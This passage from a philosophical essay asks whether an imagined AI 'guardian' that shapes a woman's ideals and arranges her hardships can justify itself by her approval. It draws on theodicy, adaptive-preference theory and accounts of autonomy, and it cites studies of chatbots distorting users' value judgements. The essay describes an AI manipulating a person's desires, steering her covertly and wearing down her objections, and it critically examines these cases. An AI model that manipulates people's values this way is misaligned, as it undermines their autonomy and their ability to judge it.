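Despite the paper's title, the change was in people's judgement of particular acts. Someone can become more lenient towards the manager and still care as much about fairness, for instance because the chatbot suggested a good reason for the promotion. People's views on how severely to punish the same acts did not change consistently. This may mean that the effect was shallow, although Teng and colleagues attribute it to having told the chatbot to target only ratings of immorality.

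### Handing value judgements to an AI

People often ask an AI to make moral judgements for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Among other things, they looked for value judgement distortion, in which a conversation leads someone to judge in a way that is untrue to their own values. They define values as deep guiding principles that hold across situations, which is close to what ideals are. Because a transcript rarely reveals what someone valued beforehand, they mostly measured the potential for distortion, which they found where users handed moral judgements over to Claude.

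According to Anthropic's summary of the research, this potential was severe in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and mild in about 1 in 70. In typical cases, Claude called someone's behaviour "toxic" or told users what to put first in their relationships. Users usually asked for these judgments and accepted them with little resistance.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred, and found them for beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and for actions in 0.018%, but found none for value judgements. The lack of signs for value judgements is only slightly reassuring. People who sent messages that Claude had drafted sometimes came back and said they regretted it, but someone who has adopted a new value from Claude has no reason to complain and may never mention it.

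A separate sample consisted of conversations that users had chosen to rate, which may not be typical. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average. They gave below-average ratings when there were signs that their value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. As with Mara, the AI had apparently changed what these users relied on to judge it, and their ratings showed no sign of the problem.

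### What nobody has measured

Researchers have studied each half of the loop separately. The persuasion experiments show people changing in response to AI, and CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) shows that ChatGPT also adapts to its users. In the days before the 2026 American midterm elections, 160 users asked it the same political questions with its memory of them switched on and off. With memory on, its answers leaned slightly further (0.10 standard deviations) towards the user's own party. Nobody has followed the same people and their AI for long enough to see whether the two changes reinforce each other.

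No one has measured whether years of using AI, or hardships chosen by an AI, change a person's ideals of character. A recent experiment shows how a study might begin. iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad* reports that researchers randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one. Those who gave them up for longer were slightly less lonely afterwards, though their general well-being was no different. The reported results don't cover values, but researchers could easily ask participants in a similar experiment what kind of person they want to be.

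Two weeks without AI would probably not undo an ideal that someone has held since childhood. To find out how a guardian affects people's ideals, researchers would have to follow children with and without one for decades, starting when they are young. If guardians became common, it might be hard to find enough children without one.

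## Has theology already met a guardian who reshapes what sufferers want?

Theologians have argued for centuries about a being who makes people, lets them suffer for their own good and may change what they want along the way. The philosopher Eleonore Stump discusses this at length in *Wandering in Darkness* (2010), which builds on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Her God is in roughly the position of Mara's guardian, and she sets him strict conditions.

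### When God may allow suffering

Stump thinks suffering depends on what the sufferer cares about. Some things, such as health and love, are part of any person's flourishing. Others matter to a particular woman because she has set her heart on them, and losing them can break her heart even if she flourishes in other ways. Stump calls desires for these things the desires of the heart, and thinks they should be for people or serious projects. Mara's wish to become patient might qualify, if becoming patient counts as a project.

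Cleveland and Cleveland write in *The defeat of heartbreak* that Stump follows Aquinas in holding that God may allow suffering only if it makes available a benefit that goes primarily to the sufferer and can outweigh the good of avoiding the suffering. Suffering must also be the best way to get that benefit in the circumstances. The sufferer can still refuse the benefit, in which case nothing makes up for the suffering, although God was right to allow it.

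In his review of *Wandering in Darkness*, Draper describes a further condition, which he calls the consent constraint, on suffering that the victim has not agreed to in any respect. Such suffering must save the sufferer from a greater harm, which in Stump's account is permanent separation from God. God may not impose it just to make a good life better. The rule is looser for people who have agreed in some respect, even tacitly. A soldier hopes to avoid suffering but accepts the risk of it to win a war, and Stump thinks that Christians have likewise accepted suffering to grow closer to God. Draper asks how this could apply to people who have faith without understanding that it commits them to accepting suffering.

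Mara's guardian needs the looser rule because nothing terrible would happen to her if she stayed impatient. Without her agreement, it could not justify making her wait eight months for a gear. She has agreed, but because of an ideal that the guardian helped to form. It is as if an army had raised a boy on stories of glorious battles and then justified his service by saying that he had volunteered. Stump's conditions do not address this problem. Her account covers only the suffering of mentally competent adults, so it leaves out childhood, when the guardian would help to form the ideal.

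### Getting what one wanted in another form

Stump does not think flourishing alone can make up for a broken heart. One of her examples is the biblical story of Mary of Bethany, whose brother Lazarus dies because Jesus does not come in time to heal him. Jesus later brings Lazarus back to life. Suppose Jesus had only comforted Mary and drawn her closer to himself. She would have been glad of the loss that brought her closer to him, while still longing for her brother. Stump regards such a divided will as a harm in itself.

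Mary could end the conflict by giving up her desire for her brother. Stump calls advice to do this "stern-minded" and rejects it as inhuman. She thinks a loving God would instead satisfy the desire in a deeper form. She compares the change to a protein refolding into a new shape while remaining the same protein. Her best-known example is Victor Klemperer, who had set his heart on writing a study of eighteenth-century French literature. The Nazis denied him access to books and put him to forced labour. He kept a diary that became celebrated after his death, and Stump thinks he got his heart's desire in writing it.

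Kraus (2012), in *On the Desires of the Heart in Stump's Theodicy*, finds two ideas in Stump's account. If Stump means that people literally get what they wanted, it is hard to see why Klemperer's diaries count as what he wanted. Almost any two desires match if we describe them vaguely enough, and any good thing that happens to a man could then be called what he wanted all along. Klemperer also wrote his French study after the war, so on Stump's reading he fulfilled the same desire twice.

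The other idea is that people come to want everything as a gift from God. Kraus thinks this idea works if Aquinas's appeal to the afterlife does. A woman who wants her project in this way can lose it and still wait in trust, because she wants God most. But the project has then become a means to something else, and another means could replace it. Stump still values the desire and encourages the woman to keep hoping, but in Kraus's view this is very close to the stern-minded advice.

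In *Wandering in Darkness: Further Reflections*, Stump (2012) replies to her critics and denies that we should tell desires apart by their objects. She cites an O. Henry story about a poor couple at Christmas, in which the wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch, while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. Stump thinks both get their heart's desire in a better form than they had imagined, because it comes as an expression of love. In her view, a desire can change form and remain the same desire if the deeper desire behind it persists.

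She accepts that the deeper desire can't be described too vaguely. Klemperer may have wanted to use his talents, but he wanted to use them to write a book, and success in hand-to-hand combat would not have satisfied him. Even if Kraus is right that the French study and the diaries answer to different desires, she argues, Klemperer still got what he really wanted in wanting to write the study. The stern-minded would have people be content with God alone, but Job ends up with camels as well as closeness to God.

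Cleveland and Cleveland try to define the limit more exactly. In some of Stump's examples, the person goes on wanting the same thing but comes to want it as a gift from God. In others, including Klemperer's, a new object replaces the old one. They count such a replacement as a reshaped desire only if the sufferer can reasonably see both objects as versions of something more general that she wants, and if the new one satisfies that general desire more deeply. The general desire must also keep something particular to the original, which in love is the person or the relationship and in a project is its goals. If a woman's beloved rejects her for ever, her desire might therefore be reshaped into wanting to give him compassion, which is still a way of loving him, but not into wanting to take up the violin.

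This test rules out one of Stump's own suggestions, that someone who can never complete a project can offer God whatever she is still able to do, because such an offering may have nothing to do with the project's goals. Cleveland and Cleveland propose that she instead entrust the goals to God. Her desire is then fulfilled only if God achieves them in some other way.

This requirement would help us judge a guardian, because a guardian could not meet it just by changing the person. If Mara set her heart on getting the town's tower clock to run again, and her hands became too stiff for the work, the guardian would have to make sure somebody got the clock running. The requirement also counts against the expeditions that turned her from patience to courage, because courage does not achieve what she wanted patience for, even if we call both strength of character. But the requirement depends partly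 on what Mara can reasonably see as versions of the same desire, and a guardian that has known her since childhood will have influenced what seems reasonable to her.

### When the giver has also changed the desire

If a man owes his neighbour a horse, he does not settle the debt by persuading her to prefer goats and then giving her one. He may have done her a favour, if she is really better off with the goat, but her satisfaction does not show that he has paid the debt.

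Stump's God seems to do something similar. As Cleveland and Cleveland describe her view, a conscious desire for God as someone to love develops over a lifetime, partly through suffering. Wanting a thing as a gift from God also makes it more valuable to the person, which is how a lesser good can make up for the loss of a greater one. On its own, the rejected woman's compassion is only a "consolation prize", but it outweighs the union she first wanted if she now wants to give it as part of her love for God. If she already wanted the union as a gift from God, Cleveland and Cleveland suggest that suffering may have deepened her love enough to make the compassion worth more to her. So God allows a loss that helps to change what she wants, and that change makes the substitute enough.

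Stump could reply that the deeper desire came before the suffering. The wife in O. Henry's story loved her husband before Christmas, and he did not make her love him so that she would be pleased with combs she could no longer wear. Stump holds that everyone, in wanting to flourish, implicitly desires God, so on her view suffering brings out a desire the person already had. Mara's guardian could say the same about patience, which she admired long before the gear was late. This would show that the guardian had not changed her ideal to suit the trial, but not that the ideal was independent of the guardian, which had encouraged it since she was six.

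Stump has a better answer. She requires the benefit to outweigh the suffering in objective value as well as in value to the sufferer. The benefit has to bring the person into a loving relationship with God or deepen an existing one. Such a benefit can count even though God altered the desire it fulfils, because there is a reason apart from the desire to think the change was for the better. Without that requirement, God could point only to the sufferer's satisfaction, just as the man with the goat can point only to his neighbour's.

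Stump also holds that people can be wrong about whether their desires have been fulfilled, which allows her to say that Klemperer got his heart's desire without knowing it. Green (2012), in *Transparency and the Desires of the Heart*, objects that nobody is completely ignorant of their own desires. Klemperer might have answered that the diaries had nothing to do with what he wanted, and he could well have known better than his interpreters. For the same reason, a guardian could not dismiss Mara's complaints by claiming to have satisfied a deeper wish she didn't know she had.

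Green adds that receiving a heart's desire usually requires some inner healing, which brings clearer self-knowledge, so people who have received theirs should normally know it. He thinks that people whose suffering has left them less divided and more committed to the good are best placed to judge whether God and suffering are compatible. But the process has also changed these people the most.

### Rewarding one's own gifts

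Augustine addressed an older form of this question in *On Grace and Free Will*, written in 426 or 427. He was arguing against the Pelagians, who held that God forgives sins freely but grants eternal life in return for people's merits. His example was the apostle Paul, who expected a crown from God because he had fought the good fight and kept the faith. Augustine traced these merits to God's grace and concluded that God, in rewarding Paul, crowns "His own gifts".

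Augustine accepted talk of merit as long as people admitted that their merits were gifts. He wanted to stop them from taking the credit. It did not trouble him that God rewarded merits God had given, because God was the judge and nobody was using Paul's crown to find out whether God was good. In the guardian's case, Mara is the judge. If the guardian formed her ideal and she then praises it for her trials, it has produced the praise it receives.

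If God produces the good will, it is hard to see what part the human will plays. In her reading of Aquinas, Stump tries to leave it a small but real part. As Draper explains, Stump thinks people are divided against themselves. They prefer pleasure and power to greater goods, and hide from themselves that they know better. To become whole, they need to want a will that wills the good, but they cannot form this desire unaided. God could produce it in them, but he wants a union of two wills, and then the only will would be his own.

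However, a person can stop refusing God's help without yet accepting it, a state that Stump calls quiescence. God then gives her the desire for a good will, and over time helps her bring her other desires into line with it. Augustine might ask who gave her the ability to stop refusing. Stump could answer that the person has only stopped doing something bad, and has not yet done anything good that would need such an explanation.

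The desire for a will that wills the good is much like an ideal, since people judge their other desires by it. So Stump's God does implant an ideal, but only in people who have freely stopped resisting him. They could have prevented this by continuing to resist, an option Mara did not have at six.

How much a veto protects people depends on why they stop using it. Stump thinks suffering is God's best means of bringing people to this point, though it guarantees nothing, because in her account nothing determines their choice in advance. But a guardian might be able to predict how many bad months would end Mara's resistance. Suppose it wanted to make her braver, asked her every evening whether she still objected, and kept up the hardship until she was too tired to answer. She would have stopped refusing, but few people would say she had freely let the guardian change her.

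### Whether it would help to hide

Hick protects human freedom differently. He argues that God must keep people at an "epistemic distance", which means that the world must not make his existence obvious. Hemmingsen explains that, for Hick, people created directly in God's presence would be overwhelmed by his power and goodness. They would be extensions of his will, not independent beings who could come to love him freely. At a distance, they may or may not become aware of God, and nothing forces their response.

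Davies (1976), in *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy*, objects that people could be certain that God exists and still reject him, because accepting him involves self-denial, obedience and a willingness to suffer. Trakakis (2007), in *An epistemically distant God?*, also concludes that people could freely enter a relationship with a God who was not hidden. The objection seems right about Mara, who knows that her guardian exists and could still tell it to stop. But Davies recognises that whether people could refuse is partly a psychological question, and the constant presence of a vastly wiser protector might make refusal rare, though still possible.

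Suppose Mara's guardian did hide, and she thinks the gear is late because of a strike and the apprentice turned up by chance. She can't admire patience in order to please a guardian she doesn't know about, so hiding removes one kind of pressure. But the stories it chose for her when she was six would have shaped her ideals just as well, and she would have no reason to wonder who chose them and no way to ask the guardian to stop.

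Hick did not mean epistemic distance to protect people's ideals. Trakakis argues that it concerns the freedom to enter a relationship with God, not the freedom to choose between good and evil. According to Hemmingsen, Hick saw that God could have kept people at an epistemic distance and still made them morally perfect, so he needed the separate claim that earned virtue is worth more than virtue God simply gives. Hick's hidden God also influences people's inclinations. Hick thinks that human beings have an innate tendency to experience the world in religious terms, and Davies objects that, on Hick's account, God also gives them a nature prone to sin.

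The hidden God's influence over each person is limited because Hick's world runs on general laws. A God who leaves the weather to physics is not using it to steer Mara in particular. But a hidden guardian that fitted every trial to her would be steering her all the time, and hiding would conceal the steering without reducing it. Guardians therefore have a reason to disclose what they do, though disclosure would not undo the influence.

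Hick also believed that everyone will accept God in the end, if necessary after death. Davies finds this baffling, because people who can choose God must also be able to reject him, and he does not see how they could if their salvation is guaranteed. A guardian with enough time could put Mara in a similar position. If it kept rearranging her life until she approved, however long that took, her approval would be certain from the start.

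### What a guardian cannot borrow from God

Theists can accept God's influence on people's desires because they believe that he is perfectly good and that he directs those desires towards a real good. For Aquinas and Stump, union with God is the greatest good a human being can have, so when God draws a woman's desires towards himself, he draws them towards what is best for her. This justification doesn't extend to an AI. If Mara's guardian taught her to want her clocks mainly as gifts from it, and to welcome each disappointment for bringing them closer, her friends would have good reason to be alarmed.

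Mara also has less reason to trust her guardian than a believer has to trust God. Kraus points out that Stump's sufferers can wait in trust because they believe God loves them. Cleveland and Cleveland likewise expect God to achieve the goals of a thwarted project because he is perfectly loving and has the knowledge and power to do it. Mara cannot assume that her guardian is good if that is what she is trying to find out. Even a guardian that loved her might be mistaken about what was good for her, whereas Stump's God could not be. To justify changing her ideals in the way Stump justifies God, the guardian would need an account of what is good for people that did not depend on their approval.

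The benefits an AI guardian could offer are smaller too. Stump's God offers everlasting union with himself, and Hick relies on a life after death in which soul-making continues. If an AI guardian broke someone's spirit, there might be no later life in which to repair the damage.

Finally, Stump aims to show less than a guardian would need to. She offers what philosophers of religion call a defence, which describes a world where God would have good reasons to allow suffering. It need only be consistent with itself and with uncontested evidence, and she does not claim that all of it is true. This is a fair answer to the argument that suffering disproves God's existence. A guardian could likewise describe to Mara a world in which a good guardian would have sent her the quarrelsome apprentice, but a bad guardian could give her the same description.

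## Are ideals formed under a guardian adaptive preferences?

A guardian cannot claim God's perfect goodness, but it could point out that Mara has what she wants. Philosophers who write about poverty and oppression distrust this kind of defence, because people with few options often come to want little. They call a preference adaptive if it formed in response to limited options in a way that seems to weaken its authority. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, applies the idea to people's values and principles too, so it may cover ideals as well. If Mara's ideal is adaptive, that might explain why her endorsement proves so little.

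### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a hungry fox cannot reach a bunch of grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster used the fox to raise a problem for utilitarians who judge social choices by how well they satisfy individual wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing if he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his not wanting them is a poor reason to keep them from him.

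This suggests testing the fox by giving him a ladder. If he then wants the grapes, their height had put him off. If he has lost his taste for grapes, he will leave them. Elster's formal version is fairly lenient. It allows the fox to become indifferent between grapes and berries once the grapes are out of reach, but not to reverse his ranking of them.

Settling for second best passes this test. Enoch imagines a teenager who would most like to compose great music, and would rather be a philosopher than a lawyer. When she discovers that she lacks the talent to compose, she chooses philosophy over law, as she always would have. Her preference is adaptive only if she convinces herself that she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. A fox who gives up because the climb is dangerous can likewise still admit that the grapes are sweet. So if Mara puts up with a quarrelsome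 apprentice because she can't find another, her choice is not adaptive, but it is still in doubt why she admires patience more than boldness.

People can also adjust their wants deliberately, by recognising that some options are closed and taking up projects they can complete. Elster calls this character planning and thinks it is compatible with autonomy, whereas adaptation happens "behind the back" of the person. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two differ but denies that being unconscious is what makes adaptation bad. Nobody consciously decides to be hungry, yet hunger does not usually threaten autonomy.

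Elster also distinguishes adaptation from character planning by what drives produce and what meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, guide. Drives produce adaptation, and meta-preferences guide character planning. Colburn answers with an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman's upbringing taught her to want to be an obedient wife. She would rather not wash the dishes, but she suppresses this wish because she wants to have only obedient wishes. By Elster's contrast she is planning her character, even if she wants to be obedient only because her society offers independent women so little. Mara's ideal is also a meta-preference, so by the same contrast she is planning her character whenever she curbs her resentment, even if the guardian gave her the ideal.

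Colburn instead proposes asking whether the influence is covert, meaning that it can explain what the person wants only if it stays hidden. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. Someone who learns about the trick may still want ice cream, but she will then either have found other reasons or regard the desire as a craving she would rather not have. Similarly, the fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he realised that he believed it only because they were too high.

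Elster also separates adaptation from manipulation by other people. The fox talks himself out of wanting the grapes without help. People under a harsh ruler may likewise resign themselves to their lot, and their resignation may suit the ruler, but it doesn't follow that the ruler planned it. This distinction is harder to apply to a guardian, which could close off an option because it knew that Mara would then persuade herself she had never wanted it. The guardian would then be manipulating her through adaptation.

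### When injustice did the shaping

Enoch thinks a preference is less a person's own when injustice helped to cause it, not merely because it is adaptive. He describes a young woman in a very conservative society where women commonly go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She wholeheartedly prefers to live like this. Some theories of autonomy would have to call her preference fully her own, because she has no inner conflict about it. Enoch thinks the lack of conflict may only show how deep the oppression goes.

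Enoch does not think the content of her preference is the problem either. If another woman went hungry for her husband's sake purely out of love, in a place where nobody expected it, he would see no failure of autonomy. The woman in the conservative society differs because a social order that violated her rights shaped what she wanted. The history of the fox's preference matters in the same way. If the grapes simply hang too high, his change of heart may be irrational, but it is his own. But if he was entitled to grapes within his reach and Aesop took them away for the sake of his fable, the fox's new preference is not autonomous.

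An injustice in a preference's history makes the preference less autonomous only if the fact that it was unjust mattered to how the preference arose. Normally, the injustice must also have been done to the person who has the preference. Enoch imagines being kidnapped and locked for years in a room with a piano and little else. If he comes to love playing and still loves it after his release, he thinks the love is his own, although he admits he can't say exactly what makes this case different. The loss of autonomy is greater when the injustice is more serious and when it played a larger part in producing the preference.

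In Enoch's view, consent that rests on such a preference may lack its usual force. If someone lies to the teenager about her musical talent, and she gives up music and lets you take her instruments, her permission may not fully entitle you to them, even if you didn't tell the lie. One of the main reasons for leaving people's choices alone is also weaker here. Enoch stresses that this is not in itself a reason to interfere, and that there may be other reasons not to.

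A person can repair a preference that injustice produced by making it her own. Enoch suggests that she might have to understand how injustice produced it and then endorse it. But her motives for endorsing it must not also come from injustice. If a guardian had wronged Mara throughout her childhood, she might have trouble finding a motive that didn't.

### Good from one point in time and bad from another

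Whether a preference is good for the person who has it is a separate question. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the answer can depend on when we ask. Some experiences transform people so much that different things are good for them afterwards. If such an experience leaves a woman with an adaptive preference, satisfying it may now be better for her than the alternatives. Yet before the change, a different transformation might have been better for her. The same preference can therefore be good for her from the later point of view and bad from the earlier one. Terlazzo argues that this holds on all the most widely defended theories of well-being.

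### Three ways to make Mara patient

The accounts come apart when we vary Mara's history. Consider three versions:

- **Her options were narrowed.** At nineteen, Mara wants to go to sea. The guardian believes she will be happier ashore and sees to it that no ship takes her on. Within two years she is telling people that sailors are just people who can't sit still, and she has begun to admire those who can.
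- **Her options were widened but steered.** The guardian offers Mara more possible lives than her town ever could, including a place on a ship. It also steers her towards patience with stories, praise and a well-timed meeting with an old clockmaker. She could go to sea, but never wants to.
- **Her ideal was raised.** Left to herself, Mara would have been satisfied with being good-natured when things went well. The guardian brings her to admire patience, which is much harder.

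| Is there an objection? | Narrowed | Widened but steered | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster's test | Yes, if she would want the sea again once it was open to her | No | Only if the ideal depends on what the guardian makes possible |
| Colburn's test | Yes, if she could not keep her ideal for the same reasons once she saw why she had it | Only if the steering had to be hidden to work | Only if the persuasion had to be hidden to work |
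| Enoch | Yes, if the guardian had no right to keep her ashore | Only if the steering involved some separate wrong | Only if the guardian used unjust means |
| Terlazzo | Perhaps at nineteen, even if not at forty | Only if another path would have been better for her beforehand | Only if another path would have been better for her beforehand |

The narrowed Mara is most like the fox. If a captain offered her a place at twenty-one, she might accept and discover that sailors were not so bad. At forty she might turn him down. By then she may have learned what is good about patience, or a preference that began as sour grapes may have become a habit. We can't tell which from a test run so late. We would need to know what she would have come to admire if a captain had taken her on at nineteen.

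Enoch's account applies whether or not Mara would still go to sea. If the guardian wronged her by keeping her ashore, her patience remains less her own at forty, unless she has since made it her own. If the shipping company had gone bankrupt instead, she might have talked herself out of wanting to go to sea in the same way, and Enoch would see no loss of autonomy. Enoch also holds that people who choose the best of a bad set of options have not consented to the set. If Mara, stuck ashore, chose clock repair over bookkeeping, the guardian could not cite her choice as agreement to losing a life at sea.

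By forty, the narrowed Mara may be so attached to slow work that repairing clocks is better for her than a voyage would be. On Terlazzo's view, losing the sea at nineteen could still have been bad for her, because a life at sea might have made her into someone who flourished there more than she does repairing clocks. The guardian could not answer the nineteen-year-old's complaint by describing how happy she would be at forty.

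The steered Mara is harder to help because the guardian has taken nothing away from her, so giving her a ladder changes nothing. Colburn's test may detect some of the steering. Praise need not be covert, since it can move a child who knows that her teacher wants her to be patient. But if meeting the clockmaker impressed Mara only because it felt like fate, it would not have impressed her had she known that the guardian arranged it. If she kept the ideal after finding out, something else would have to explain why she holds it. The Mara who knows what her guardian does, and roughly why, may therefore pass Colburn's test, although her guardian may also have influenced the reasons she now gives.

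Enoch's account rules out the obvious complaint that steering is unjust because it deprives Mara of an ideal of her own. The injustice is supposed to explain her loss of autonomy, so the explanation would be circular if the injustice were that same loss. There has to be some other wrong, such as a lie, a broken promise or an earlier violation of her autonomy, and a careful guardian might commit none of these.

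A critic could reply that it is unjust for anyone to have so much power over a child's ideals without answering to somebody else. This avoids the circle, because the injustice would lie in the arrangement and would exist even if the guardian never used its power. But this claim about justice is controversial, and it might also apply to parents in isolated places. Enoch could probably accept that, since he grants that on some theories of justice many of our preferences are less than fully autonomous.

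Raising an ideal looks like the opposite of sour grapes, because Mara ends up wanting more. But her ideal may still fail the ladder test. Without the guardian, she might have had to rush every repair to pay the rent, and might have thought patience a luxury for people with nothing to do. If she would think so again as soon as the guardian stopped paying the rent, her ideal depends on her options as much as the fox's distaste does. If she would still admire patience and regret having less time for it, her ideal passes the test. People often come to admire something only after someone gives them the chance to try it, and we usually count that as learning.

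Enoch considers someone who wants something bad until other people use unjust means to make her want something better. He thinks her new preference, though good, still lacks full autonomy. So even a well-meaning guardian that had raised Mara's ideal by inventing a heroically patient grandmother could not excuse the lie by pointing to how well Mara turned out. If it had told her true stories instead, she would probably have no complaint under Enoch's account.

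In the opening story, the guardian mostly steered Mara, and perhaps also raised her. The objections from theories of adaptive preference therefore apply most strongly to a different kind of guardian from hers. Her guardian may have helped form her ideal without the ideal being adaptive in Elster's sense or unjustly caused in Enoch's.

### When the life and the ideal fit each other

The fox changes only what he wants, so an observer can still see that he is hungry and that the vine is full of grapes. Oppression often leaves similar evidence. The woman who gives away her food may be content, but she is malnourished, and a doctor could discover this without asking what she prefers. Philosophers such as Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader, who judge adaptive preferences by what people need to flourish, can use such evidence.

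A guardian can change both Mara and her circumstances, so that her life and her ideal come to fit each other. She is healthy and skilled, and she wants more from herself than she used to. Someone looking for adaptation might ask whether she is content and growing, and on the whole she is both.

As with her endorsement, the answers would be the same if the guardian had raised her to be bold, or even obedient. An obedient Mara would be content to obey, and by her own ideal she would grow every year as she obeyed more quickly and asked fewer questions. Her contentment depends largely on how well her life fits her ideal, and she counts movement towards that ideal as growth, so neither her contentment nor her growth shows whether the ideal is good.

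If Mara had come to hate her workshop, or had grown no more patient in twenty years, we could still conclude that the guardian had probably misjudged her or set the wrong trials. Checking for contentment and growth can therefore help to expose an incompetent guardian, but it can't do much to expose a competent one with bad aims.

### Reasonable preferences with unflattering causes

A defender of Mara's ideal could point out that a preference can have an accidental cause and still be reasonable. A man may love swimming because his parents could only afford a house beside a lake, but that doesn't make swimming any less worth loving. Enoch accepts much of this. He thinks that causes we are unaware of help shape many, perhaps all, of our preferences, and that adapting is often wise. Someone who keeps chasing what she can never have does not seem more rational than someone who stops.

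But he distinguishes reasons that concern the thing a person wants from reasons that concern the state of wanting it. If still wanting to compose hurts the teenager, that is a reason to get rid of the desire, but it is not evidence that philosophy is a better career than music. He compares this to being paid to believe that the number of stars is even, which may make the belief worth having but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

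A guardian that fits trials to ideals gives people many reasons of this second sort. Whatever Mara admires, admiring it will tend to work out well for her, because the guardian will build a life around it. This makes it comfortable for her to admire patience, but it doesn't make patience admirable. In Enoch's view, her ideal can still be fully her own if she responds to such reasons, but responding to them would be a poor way to find out whether patience is worth having.

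Mara can give better reasons. Patience stops her from snapping at her apprentice and lets her finish repairs that a hasty person would ruin. These reasons are good no matter who first pointed them out to her, and she could sensibly keep her ideal even if she learned that the guardian had planned it from the start, so the reply succeeds to this extent. It also rules out some bad guardians, because if Mara admired obedience for its own sake, she would struggle to explain what was good about a pointless trial.

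However, a bold Mara could defend her ideal too. She might say that boldness had let her pull people out of the water when everyone else stood on the shore. When there are good reasons for several ideals, the guardian can encourage whichever one it likes, and its reasons may be different from Mara's. Mara could be right to admire patience even if her guardian had encouraged it because patient people complain less.

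## Can ideals that someone else instilled be a person's own?

Mara's reasons for admiring patience may be good even though her guardian first gave them to her, but she might still wonder whether the ideal is really hers. Philosophers treat this as a question about autonomy, or governing one's life by motives that are one's own. If the guardian's influence has taken away Mara's autonomy, that would explain why her endorsement proves so little; otherwise, her endorsement may deserve more weight.

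### Wanting to want

In the best-known account, published in 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that people act freely when the desire that moves them is the one they want to move them. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) explains the account with everyday examples. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as rest or exercise. A second-order desire is a desire about one's desires, such as wanting the urge to exercise to be stronger than the urge to rest. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's example of an unwilling addict, who can truthfully complain that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own.

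When her apprentice argues, Mara wants to snap at him and also wants to hear him out. Because of her ideal, she wants to act on the second desire. When she does, she acts freely in Frankfurt's sense, and when she snaps, she is like the unwilling addict. So Frankfurt's account makes good sense of her trial, which strengthens the desires she sides with.

But a guardian can also pass Frankfurt's test by shaping which of her desires Mara sides with. Suppose the guardian wanted her to play the violin every evening. If it gave her only an urge to practise, she might resent the urge as an intrusion. If it also gave her the wish to be a musician, she would welcome the urge, so changing more of her would help the guardian pass the test.

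Frankfurt allowed that somebody else could be responsible for a person's having free will. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes him denying that the origin of the conditions leading to a choice affects how autonomous the choice is. His view has some merit, because Mara can't change her childhood, but she can decide what to do about the desires it left her with.

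However, it is unclear why her second-order desires should have final authority. If they have it because she has a third-order desire to keep them, we can ask the same question about that desire, and so on without end. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because those desires may also come from indoctrination or manipulation.

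According to Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, Frankfurt's notion of wholeheartedness is meant to stop this regress, because people who stand behind a desire without reservation don't need to consult a further level. This may explain where reflection ends, but it makes the guardian's task easier. Mara has miserable evenings and occasional doubts. If her guardian had raised her more thoroughly, she would have had fewer of them and would have counted as more clearly autonomous.

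### Ann's values in Beth

On Frankfurt's account, whether an ideal is a person's own depends only on the state of their mind at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts such "snapshot" theories with historical ones, which also consider how people came to be as they are, including their education.

The philosopher Alfred Mele supports the historical view with a story. Ann is devoted to her work, while Beth is just as talented but cares about many other things. Somebody who wants Beth to work harder has her brainwashed overnight, so that she wakes with Ann's values in place of her own. *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility* (Cyr, 2019) tells a simplified version in which Beth is a student who had planned a camping trip. She is surprised to find that she would rather study, weighs the reasons on both sides and stays at home.

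Beth wants to study and wants to have that desire, so Frankfurt's view implies that she is as free as Ann. Yet many people think that Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not. Since the two women now have the same values, the difference must lie in how they got them.

Many people judge these cases the same way when the new values are better. De Marco and Cyr describe another of Mele's characters, a killer called Chuck, who wakes up with the values of an exceptionally kind woman and begins doing charitable deeds. Some philosophers would praise him, but many think he deserves no credit. Hick would presumably agree with them, since he thought ready-made virtue was worth less than virtue people earn.

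*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes the 1991 version of John Christman's historical test for autonomy. Under this test, people are autonomous with respect to a desire if they did not resist its development when they paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Their lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Beth's new desire fails the test because she liked her life as it was and would have fought off the brainwashers if she had woken up and found them at work.

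Christman's later version, from 2009, applies to people's basic values and commitments, so it covers ideals. Quante reports that it requires people to be able to act on a value and to reflect critically on it. It also requires that they would not feel alienated from the value if they reflected at length, under a variety of conditions and without distortion, on how they came to have it. Being alienated from a value means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of one's life.

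This version is less certain to protect Beth, because the new Beth does the reflecting. She might be glad that someone stopped her from wasting time on camping trips. But a gap in her story counts against her new values. She remembers looking forward to the trip when she went to bed, and she may be unable to make sense of no longer looking forward to it when she got up.

Quante objects that the test is too weak. Ordinary people all have some inner conflicts, so to avoid demanding too much of them, Christman has to count only deep alienation as a failure of autonomy. But people can fall well short of autonomy without being so alienated that they cannot give a settled account of themselves.

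### A childhood without a gap

Mara's guardian began shaping her ideals when she was small, and she can tell a good story, without gaps, about the books, the teachers and the old clockmaker.

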